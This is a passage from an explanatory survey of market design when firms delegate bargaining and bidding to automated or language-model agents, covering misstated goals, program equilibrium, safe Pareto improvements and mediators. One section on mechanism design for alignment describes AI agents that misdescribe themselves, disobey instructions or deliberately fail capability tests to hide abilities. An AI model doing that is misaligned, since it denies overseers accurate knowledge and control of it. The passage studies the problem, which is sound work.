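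| True patience | Side | Conditions where the true value was best (of 36) | Models that did best on average with the true value (of 9) | What worked better for the other models | Average gain from the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 20 | 4 | Understating (5) | 75 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 26 | 9 | None | 18 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 13 | 4 | Overstating (3), understating (2) | 41 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 11 | 2 | Overstating (7) | 67 |

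The gains are modest. By the paper's formulas, a deal could create about 2,160 when demand was high and 960 when it was low, so a gain of 75 is about 5% of the average. The true gains are probably smaller, because each condition had only 15 negotiations per value, and picking the best of three averages produces a positive gain even when the differences are due to chance. Statistical tests found that stated patience affected payoffs, but this doesn't prove that stating a false value is better than stating the true one.

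The sellers' results are the most convincing because they fit the theory. In the standard bargaining model without private information, the side that makes the first offer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) of the gains, where δ₁ is its own patience and δ₂ is the other side's. Against an opponent whose patience is 0.9, a seller that states 0.7 gets 27%, and one that states 0.9 gets 53%. Seven of the nine models did better by overstating in this way. When the true value was 0.9, all nine did best by stating it, but they had no chance to overstate because 0.9 was the highest value tested.

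The buyers' results are harder to explain, because under the same formula understating patience should hurt them. Agents did settle sooner when the buyer stated 0.7 instead of 0.9, but only by about 0.3 rounds on average. Much of the difference probably comes from how particular models bargain.

Liang and Xu's test also leaves out two important parts of the problem. First, the other agent saw the stated patience in its own prompt and had no reason to doubt it, which is closer to Fershtman and Judd's public contracts than to a private instruction. Second, only one side changed its number at a time, and Liang and Xu leave the game in which both principals choose their numbers to future work.

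### Coarse lies and fine ones

There are good reasons to think that written instructions make strategic goals more useful. A principal can set a false limit, describe a false payoff, order a particular move or change the emphasis, and it can easily test different prompts before using one. A false limit can influence the other side within a single negotiation, through what the agent says and what it refuses. A principal whose agent leaks information also has one more reason to understate its budget. Stated patience was by far the strongest influence on how Liang and Xu's agents divided the gains, accounting for 90% of the variation that their design explained.

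The argument against applying these results to language-model agents is that a principal can predict or measure little about the effect of stating a false goal. Suppose a false goal raises a firm's average profit by 12.5%, as the best lie did in the Cournot example, and the profit from each deal has a standard deviation of half the average. The firm would need about 250 negotiations with the true goal in the prompt and another 250 with the false one to detect the gain reliably, and either side might switch to a new model before then.

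Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different lies. Language-model agents are probably too erratic for the finely chosen lies in the Cournot and click markets to work. Stating a lower price limit or claiming to be more patient works more simply, by making the agent hold out for more. Even a very imprecise agent should still tend to do that, although an extreme claim can lose the deal.

The size of the principal also affects how well it can test a prompt. A firm that negotiates with thousands of suppliers can compare two prompts over hundreds of real deals. Someone buying one car can only practise against a simulated seller, as Imas and colleagues' participants did, and the real seller's agent may behave differently.

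## Designing markets that expect delegation

A market designer can't stop principals from entering false numbers or writing false prompts, but can look for rules under which lying gains them nothing. The standard result about such rules is the revelation principle.

### What the revelation principle requires

In some markets, participants act on private information, such as what an item is worth to them. If such a market has an equilibrium, the revelation principle implies that an operator can produce the same outcomes by asking participants for this information and playing their equilibrium strategies for them. Answering honestly is then an equilibrium of the new market.

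In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $2, each bids half its value in equilibrium. An operator could instead ask each bidder for its value and bid half of that on its behalf. A bidder with a value of $1 that reports honestly then bids 50 cents, wins half the time and earns 25 cents on average. If it reports either 60 cents or $1.40, it earns 21 cents on average. A false report makes the operator bid as it would for a bidder with a different value, which the bidder could have done itself in the original auction but had no reason to do.

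Dube argues that delegation puts this principle into practice, because agents find the equilibrium that a designer would struggle to compute. Dube also proves that principals have little to gain by lying even when their agents make small mistakes. For example, if no agent could raise its principal's payoff by more than 2 cents by acting differently, no principal can gain more than 2 cents by lying.

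But the proof treats each agent as a fixed rule that turns only its own principal's report into an action. With Kolumbus and Nisan's Cournot agents, firm 2's output also depends on what firm 1 reports.

Suppose we change the Cournot example so that firm 1's unit cost is equally likely to be 1/2 or 3/8, and firm 2, whose cost is 1/2, knows only these odds. In equilibrium, firm 2 produces 7/48 in both cases, while firm 1 produces 17/96 if its cost is 1/2 and 23/96 if its cost is 3/8. Now suppose an operator follows a fixed rule of playing these outputs for the firms, based on the cost firm 1 reports. If firm 1's true cost is 1/2, it earns about 0.031 by reporting honestly and 0.027 by reporting 3/8. Lying earns firm 1 less because it no longer affects firm 2's output.

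A market that collects goals and plays the agents' equilibrium is guaranteed to reward honest reporting only if that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the game the principals would have played themselves, given their true aims and private information. The platform must also follow its stated rules, because otherwise it could charge a bidder the full value the bidder reported. It also needs accurate probabilities and enough computing power to find the equilibrium.

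### Fixing how agents bid

A platform that supplies the agents can make them bid uniformly in a first-price auction, which makes the auction auto-bidding incentive compatible (AIC). According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, the platform can also compute the equilibrium for advertisers with budgets, whereas even approximating the equilibrium of a second-price auction is PPAD-complete.

However, advertisers get less for their money. Suppose the shoe shop bids on its four searches with a target of $10, and rivals bid what they did before, but the winner now pays its own bid:

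| Search | Rival's bid per click | Shop's bid with one $10 target | Target that just wins in a separate campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| "buy trail shoes" | $0.50 | $1.00 | $5.01 |
| "running shoes" | $0.60 | $0.50 | $12.01 |
| "marathon training" | $0.80 | $0.40 | $20.01 |
| "shoe repair" | $0.60 | $0.20 | $30.01 |

With one campaign, the shop wins only "buy trail shoes" and gets 10 sales for $100. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that advertisers may respond by splitting a campaign into several with different limits. If the shop runs separate campaigns for the first three searches, with the targets in the last column, it gets 19 sales for about $190, still an average of $10 a sale.

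None of these three targets is the shop's true target. The auction satisfies AIC despite this because AIC assumes each advertiser states only one target, and splitting lets the shop state three. The shop needs to know roughly what its rivals bid, but it can find out by lowering each target until it stops winning.

The platform could apply one multiplier to all of an advertiser's campaigns. But a shop that earns more on boots than on sandals has a legitimate reason to set a different target for each, and any shop could evade the rule by opening a second account.

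### Allocating directly from stated goals

A platform can also replace separate agents with a single procedure that collects every advertiser's budget and target, then decides who gets each query and what everyone pays. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) gives the conditions under which reporting truthfully to such a procedure is a dominant strategy for value maximizers.

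For budgets, one condition is that an advertiser must never win less by stating a larger budget. The click market breaks this condition in the equilibria where the shop gets 28.5 sales with a stated budget of $100 but 26 with $120. The other is that if a larger stated budget wins more, the payment must exceed the smaller budget. Otherwise a shop with $100 could state $120, win more and still stay within its true budget.

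The condition on payments is strict. Suppose every extra cent of stated budget wins a shop slightly more. If a shop states $120, it has to pay more than $119.99, or a shop with a budget of $119.99 would state $120 too. So an honest shop has to spend essentially its whole budget. A value maximizer doesn't mind this, but a shop that wants to keep some of the money has a reason to understate its budget. A shop that can tolerate paying slightly more than its true budget may also overstate it.

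In *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026) study bidders whose values and minimum returns are both private. They show that in a truthful auction, the rule for who wins fully determines what everyone pays. Their auctions earn close to the most that a truthful auction without randomness can, and are guaranteed to earn a fraction of what the best truthful auction of any type could.

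Direct allocation removes rivals' agents, so a false goal can't work by changing how those agents behave. But advertisers can't use their own agents either, and they have to trust one operator with both their goals and their bids.

### Measuring the gain from lying

Designers who can't prove that honesty is optimal can try to measure how far it is from optimal. Dube proposes a certificate stating that, with a given confidence, no principal can gain more than a certain amount by misreporting. The certificate identifies the exact version of the agents that the designer tested.

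Dube proves that calculating the exact gain from a false report can be impractical. Suppose a false report wins an item worth $1 whenever the private information of 50 other principals, each with two possible types, satisfies some logical formula. The expected gain in dollars is then the share of the 2⁵⁰ combinations that satisfy the formula. Finding that share exactly means counting those combinations, which is #P-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. The calculation is easy if the designer can list every possible report and outcome in a table of manageable size, but prompts have too many possible wordings for that.

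Sampling avoids the need to count. The designer draws principals' true goals at random, runs the agents and estimates what the best lie would gain. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the number of samples needed is

N ≈ H² × (d + ln(n/δ)) / ε²

H is the largest possible payoff, n is the number of agents, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The term d measures how complicated the possible gains are, and is a small constant for agents that only multiply values by one number. With a maximum payoff of $1, an error of 1 cent, 1,000 agents and a 5% chance of a larger error, the formula gives about 100,000 samples. Increasing the number of agents to a million would less than double the number of samples, while halving the acceptable error would quadruple it.

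This formula covers sampling error and assumes that the designer has found the best lie for each sample. If the search misses that lie, the market looks safer than it is. Dube cites evidence that deep-learning estimates of regret tend to be too low for this reason.

The certificate also expires when the agents change. If an update moves every agent's action by at most Δ, Dube shows that the largest possible gain rises by at most 2LnΔ, where L is how fast payoffs can change as actions change. The designer can add up these bounds across updates and repeat the test only when the total exceeds a chosen margin.

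This bound is too loose for large ad markets. With 1,000 agents and L equal to 1, a change of 1 cent in every bid raises the bound by $20, which is too much for the bound to be useful when a click is worth $1. One cent can also decide who wins an auction, so payoffs jump and L may be very large or infinite. A designer who buys access to another company's language model may not know that the model has changed. Repeating the test on a schedule would often be more practical.

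A more serious limitation is that Dube's measure leaves out rivals' reactions, so it would certify the Cournot market as safe.

### Letting agents read each other's instructions

If rivals' reactions create the reason to lie, agents might do better by reacting to the instruction itself. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied players who submit computer programs that can read one another before acting. The programs form a program equilibrium when no player can gain by submitting a different one.

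This can make honesty stable in the Cournot example. To keep the game small, suppose each firm can report only its true cost of 1/2 or the lie of 2/5 that both choose in the meta-game. The table shows firm 1's profit and then firm 2's, in thousandths:

| | Firm 2 reports 1/2 | Firm 2 reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 reports 1/2 | 27.8, 27.8 | 17.8, 31.1 |
| Firm 1 reports 2/5 | 31.1, 17.8 | 20.0, 20.0 |

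Without programs, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both firms report 2/5. Suppose instead that both submit a program that reports 1/2 if the other program is an exact copy of it, and 2/5 otherwise. Both firms then report honestly and earn 27.8. A firm that submits anything else faces a rival that reports 2/5, and earns at most 20.0.

Each firm's program has to be able to read the other's before either agent starts, and each firm has to be sure that the program it can see is the one that will run. The firms also have to know each other's true costs. A program can check what the other firm will report but not whether the report is true, so it can't distinguish a firm that falsely reports a cost of 2/5 from one that really has that cost.

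The same method can support dishonesty. If both firms replace 1/2 with 5/8 in the program, they overstate their costs, produce 1/8 each and earn 31.3, while buyers pay 3/4 instead of 2/3. Neither firm can gain by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz's general result allows a wide range of outcomes, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. A designer who wants low prices therefore has a good reason to hide instructions from competitors.

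Oesterheld (2018) points out in *Robust program equilibrium* that checking for exact copies is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two agents that refuse to cooperate because one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Two prompts with the same meaning but different wording would have the same problem.

Researchers have found ways to avoid this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other as long as they can search for long enough proofs. This works for short, precise programs, but nobody has a practical way to prove what a language model will do in a negotiation.

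*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that simulate each other instead, which also works when the code is hard to interpret. In the Cournot example, such a program could report 1/2 with 5% probability without running a simulation. Otherwise, it would run the other firm's program and copy the result. If both firms use this program, each simulation starts another until one reports 1/2 without simulating, which takes about 20 steps on average. Both firms then report 1/2. A firm that always reports 2/5 against this program earns only about 20.6.

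The simple version doesn't work with three firms, because each program has to simulate two others and the number of simulations keeps growing. The simulations would also take a lot of computation if each were a whole negotiation between language models.

Full visibility would also expose any budget or lowest acceptable price in a principal's prompt. A principal could reveal only its conditional rule, but then the other side couldn't check the hidden instructions. Duclaux and colleagues model partial visibility by giving each program a probability distribution over what the other program might be. If this distribution doesn't depend on what the other player submits, the programs can't respond to each other, and the original problem returns.

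### Changing the agents' goals together

Principals may disagree about which outcome their agents would reach, and so about which agreement would improve on it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) ask whether principals can still benefit from jointly changing their agents' instructions. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that makes no principal worse off, and can make some better off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done.

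Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to swerve. Here player 2 can also concede, but never would, because swerving is always better for it:

| Original game | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
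| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Each player may expect the other to swerve, in which case no single division of the gains looks attractive to both. So they agree that their agents will play a substitute game with these payoffs:

| Substitute game | Player 2's agent dares | Player 2's agent swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's agent dares | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1's agent swerves | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

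Each payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the agents have the same strategic problem as before. But no outcome is worse for either player, and most are better.

The players produce these payoffs by committing to what they will do after each outcome. If player 1's agent dares and player 2's swerves, player 2 concedes in the original game and receives 3 of the resulting 8 from player 1. If both agents dare, the players use a random device that makes both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12, for an average payoff of −2.

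Both players must be able to see the agreement and the agents' choices and have some way to enforce the payments, but they don't need to see each other's private instructions or understand how the agents decide. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify after the game. This kind of verification is easier to arrange than access to an agent's code.

The guarantee assumes that agents play two games the same way if only the scale of the payoffs differs. This is reasonable for software that maximizes expected payoff, but a language model might dare more often when the payoff for a crash is −2 instead of −9. If the agents would both have swerved in the original game and now both dare, each player gets −2 instead of 3. A designer would have to test the assumption with the actual models and prompts.

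*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests that designers can use the same idea to compare market rules that have several equilibria. If one set of rules is a safe improvement on another, the designer can choose it without predicting which equilibrium will occur.

### Using a mediator

Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that platforms mediate between principals who are choosing agents. A mediator could ban some choices, pay for others, recommend choices or control what principals know.

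In one example, two firms each choose a strong or a cheap model as their agent to negotiate a contract, and firm 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. Both firms pick the cheap model, firm 2 adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, firm 1 gets 4.62 and firm 2 gets 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but firm 2 is slightly worse off and would presumably oppose the ban unless firm 1 compensated it.

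A mediator, such as a platform, can sometimes change behaviour by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two firms' agents can negotiate in ordinary language or a structured format. If both use ordinary language, firm 1 gets 5 and firm 2 gets 3. If both use the structured format, firm 1 gets 3 and firm 2 gets 5. If the formats don't match, each firm loses 2. The platform promises firm 1 a bonus of 6 if it chooses ordinary language and firm 2 doesn't. Ordinary language is then better for firm 1 whatever firm 2 does, so firm 2 chooses it too, and the platform pays nothing.

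This favours firm 1, so a fairer mediator could toss a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both firms. Each would get 4 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation, because their formats would then differ.

Bans require control over the tools agents can use, and payments require a way to charge or reward principals. Promised payments work only if principals believe the platform would make them. In all these examples, the mediator knows everyone's payoffs, but it doesn't know them when principals can misstate their goals. For example, a mediator that knew both firms' costs in the Cournot market could ignore their reports.

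A mediator could still solve the privacy problem that readable instructions create. Two firms could show their full prompts to a neutral mediator, which would tell each agent only whether the other's prompt met an agreed condition. The mediator would have to be trustworthy, but neither firm would have to reveal its limits to a competitor.

### When the agent's own aims are unknown

All the remedies so far assume that the agent follows its instructions or at least behaves in a known way. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) drop this assumption in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. The designer in their model doesn't know what the agent is optimizing for, which actions it can take or what information it has. They use "preferences" to mean whatever goal would explain the agent's choices, so the theory doesn't require the agent to want things as a person does.

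The designer asks the agent about itself, then sets rewards or permissions according to the answer. These must make it worthwhile for the agent both to answer honestly and to follow the instruction it gets, because it could misdescribe itself and then ignore the instruction. In the model, an agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake an ability it lacks because it can't pass the test. With this restriction, Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle.

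Suppose a marketplace tests negotiating agents before deciding how large a deal each may close alone, and every agent prefers larger deals. If the more capable agents also have aims closer to the marketplace's, it can give higher limits to those that pass, because capable agents have no reason to fail on purpose and weaker ones can't pass. If the more capable agents have aims further from the marketplace's, it would want to give them lower limits, so they would do better to fail on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues show, in a simplified model, that asking agents about themselves is useless in this second case and that the designer should give them all the same permissions.

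They also find that with several agents, a designer can produce any outcome by scoring what each agent reports about the others, if the agents' beliefs about one another differ enough. This requires rewards that can be as large as necessary and cost nothing, which may be possible in training. A marketplace usually doesn't train the agents that use it, so permissions and fees are more realistic tools.

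This problem is different from a principal misstating its goal. In the Cournot market, both agents are already honest and obedient, so rewarding them for it would change nothing. The firm is the one misstating its cost. In Bergemann and colleagues' work, the designer is the person the agent works for, so there is no separate principal who might lie. Conversely, making honesty optimal for a shop doesn't help it much if its agent is maximizing the platform's revenue. A market open to many firms and many companies' agents may have both problems, and fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other.

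### A check that a designer can run

A designer who has chosen the rules and agents can test whether principals would gain by lying:

1. Pick a true goal for one principal and list the reports it might make.
2. For each report, start the agents from their current behaviour and run them until they settle again.
3. Calculate the principal's payoff from the final outcome using its true goal, whatever it reported.
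4. Repeat this for other goals and principals.

The table does this for firm 1 in the Cournot market, with a true cost of 0.5 and an honest rival. The middle column shows the result of a simpler check that freezes firm 2's output at 1/6 and lets only firm 1's agent respond to the report. Profits are in thousandths:

| Firm 1's reported cost | Profit if firm 2's agent is frozen | Profit after both agents settle |
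|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 27.2 | 24.4 |
| 0.50 (honest) | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| 0.45 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| 0.40 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| 0.375 | 23.9 | 31.3 |
| 0.30 | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| 0.25 | 12.2 | 27.8 |

The frozen check makes honesty look optimal, while the full check finds the profitable lies between 0.25 and 0.50.

The frozen check is still useful because it is easy to run. A platform can often use stored data to calculate what a different report would have won against the bids rivals actually made. If this check finds a profitable lie, the designer can try to fix the agent. If only the full check finds one, the designer has to look at the auction rules or at what the agents can learn about each other.

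The full check also has to include temporary reports, such as when the click-market shop briefly overstated its budget as $125. In the frozen check, this appears to raise sales only from 22.2 to about 23, but the shop gets about 36.6 once both agents adjust. A check limited to permanent reports within the true budget would miss this gain.

Calculating the possible equilibria does not show which one the agents will reach. When the shop in the click market honestly states its budget of $120, there are three possible equilibria, in which it gets 22.2, 26.0 or 36.2 sales. Which one occurs depends on where the agents start and how they adjust. The designer therefore needs to run the bidding software itself, or a close copy, and should try several starting points.

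For language-model agents, the designer can't list every possible prompt. It could pay people to try to write prompts that beat an honest one, then test the most promising on fresh negotiations so that a lucky result doesn't count as a gain. Testing each of ten prompts 250 times would take 2,500 negotiations for one true goal, about a quarter as many as Liang and Xu ran. The designer would have to repeat the tests whenever a company updated its model.
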